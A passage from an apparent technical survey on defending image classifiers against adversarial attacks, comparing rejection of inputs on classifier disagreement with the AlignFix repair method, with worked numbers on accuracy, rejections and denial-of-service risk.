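If all 10,000 daily inputs in the earlier example went to review, the review work would rise from 25 hours a day to 500, and the service would need 72 reviewers instead of four. Few operators could keep that many people in reserve. Limiting the number of reviews per user would stop one sender from filling the queue, though an attacker could open more accounts.

Arunkumar and colleagues point out that an attack on this scale is hard to hide because it raises the rejection rate far above normal. They suggest using that rise as an alarm but haven't tested one. In the queue example, if inputs were independent, the daily number of rejections would vary by about 22 by chance, so 200 extra would be noticeable. Real traffic varies more than that, and 20 rejections aimed at one customer would be too few to notice in the total.

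Monitoring also doesn't help if the operator causes the rejections. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes an attack called Mirage, in which a model's owner denies service by lowering the model's confidence on chosen kinds of input. A lender could use this to turn away certain applicants and blame the model's uncertainty. The applicants would struggle to distinguish this from the unequal rejection rates that can arise by accident.

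### Correcting the input instead of rejecting it

Repair methods try to undo an attack and return an answer. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* describes a step that changes each input in the opposite direction to an attack before classification. *Adversarial Attacks Are Reversible With Natural Supervision* describes a method that restores the natural structure an attack disrupts, and reports that it still works when the attacker knows about the defence.

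*AlignFix* (Nirala, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between a standard network and an adversarially trained one to guide the repair. It relies on the observations that each network stays fairly accurate on attacks made on the other, and that the two agree more often after a small change that moves the image towards its correct class.

The correct class is unknown, so the system changes the image slightly towards the standard network's label, using a loss that combines both networks' outputs. If both networks then give the changed image the same label, the system returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the robust network's label for the original image.

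Suppose the standard network labels an ordinary photograph of a cat "cat", but the robust network labels it "dog". The system moves the image towards "cat", the robust network changes its label to "cat", and the user gets the right answer. Now suppose an attack makes the standard network output "dog", while the robust network still outputs "cat". The system moves the image towards "dog". If the robust network keeps its label, the system returns "cat" and the attack fails. If the robust network changes its label to "dog", the system returns "dog", and the attack succeeds because the system moved the image.

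The result differs from the robust network's label only when the change makes that network switch labels. AlignFix therefore improves on the robust network if it usually switches to the right label. A very small change would correct few errors, and a large one could make the robust network accept almost any label. *Class Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification* (2025) relies on a similar assumption, that an image needs a smaller change to resemble its true class than to resemble a wrong one. With that method, the operator can adjust the balance between accuracy on legitimate inputs and accuracy under attack.

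Nirala and colleagues tested AlignFix on CIFAR and ImageNet, using ResNets and vision transformers. They report that it is highly effective against black-box attacks, whether the attacks query the system for scores, query it only for labels, or transfer from another network.

The robust network alone would stop many of these attacks, so the gain over it matters more than the gain over an undefended network. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) also caution in *RobustBlack* that researchers have mostly tested recent black-box attacks against weak defences.

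One of AlignFix's assumptions may fail when an attack changes the image more. At the budget of 16/255 that Awad and colleagues used, attacks made on robust networks also caused standard networks to mislabel most ImageNet images. If such an attack gives both networks the same wrong label, AlignFix has no disagreement to correct.

AlignFix is a defence against black-box attacks, so it isn't meant to stop an attacker who has the weights of both networks. That attacker could search for an image that the repair leads both networks to give the same wrong label. According to a copy of its rules on Ecosyste.ms, RobustBench excludes defences that, like AlignFix, run an optimisation loop on each input, because they often make gradients harder to follow without making the classifier much more robust. AlignFix also needs gradients from both networks, so an operator who rents a classifier and sees only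 its labels can't use it.

### A wrong answer or no answer

Repair replaces some rejections with answers, some of which will be wrong. Suppose a standard network labels 940 of 1,000 legitimate images correctly and a robust one labels 877 correctly, close to the averages that Fenaux and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. Both networks are right on 860 images, only the standard one is right on 80, and only the robust one is right on 17. They give the same wrong label to the other 43. Suppose the repair makes the robust network adopt the standard one's label on 60 of the 80 images, where that label is right, and on 5 of the 17, where it is wrong.

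| System | Right answers | Wrong answers | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network alone | 940 | 60 | 0 |
| Reject every disagreement | 860 | 43 | 97 |
| Repair, then use the robust label | 932 | 68 | 0 |
| Repair, then reject if they still disagree | 920 | 48 | 32 |

The last row combines the two approaches. It produces 65 fewer rejections than rejecting every disagreement, but 5 more wrong answers. If rejections and wrong answers are weighted as in Chow's rule, the combination is better when a rejection counts more than about 0.08 times as much as a wrong answer. Above 0.38 times, the standard network alone does best on these images, so only its weakness under attack could justify either form of repair.

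Repair is also less useful than rejection to an attacker who wants to deny service. If an altered picture fools only the standard network and the robust one still labels it correctly, AlignFix returns the right answer and the user notices no problem. A system that rejects on disagreement would have refused that user's input.

Repair is a poor choice for a face login, though, because it would move a stranger's photograph towards the account holder's identity before checking whether the classifiers agree. If they wrongly agreed, the stranger would get in. Asking for another photograph instead would delay a legitimate customer by a few seconds.

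There is more reason to use a repaired label in a car, because the car has to act even after a rejection. It can also treat some labels more cautiously than others. For example, it could slow down gradually if the repaired label is a lower speed limit, but keep its present speed until the next sign if the label is a higher one.
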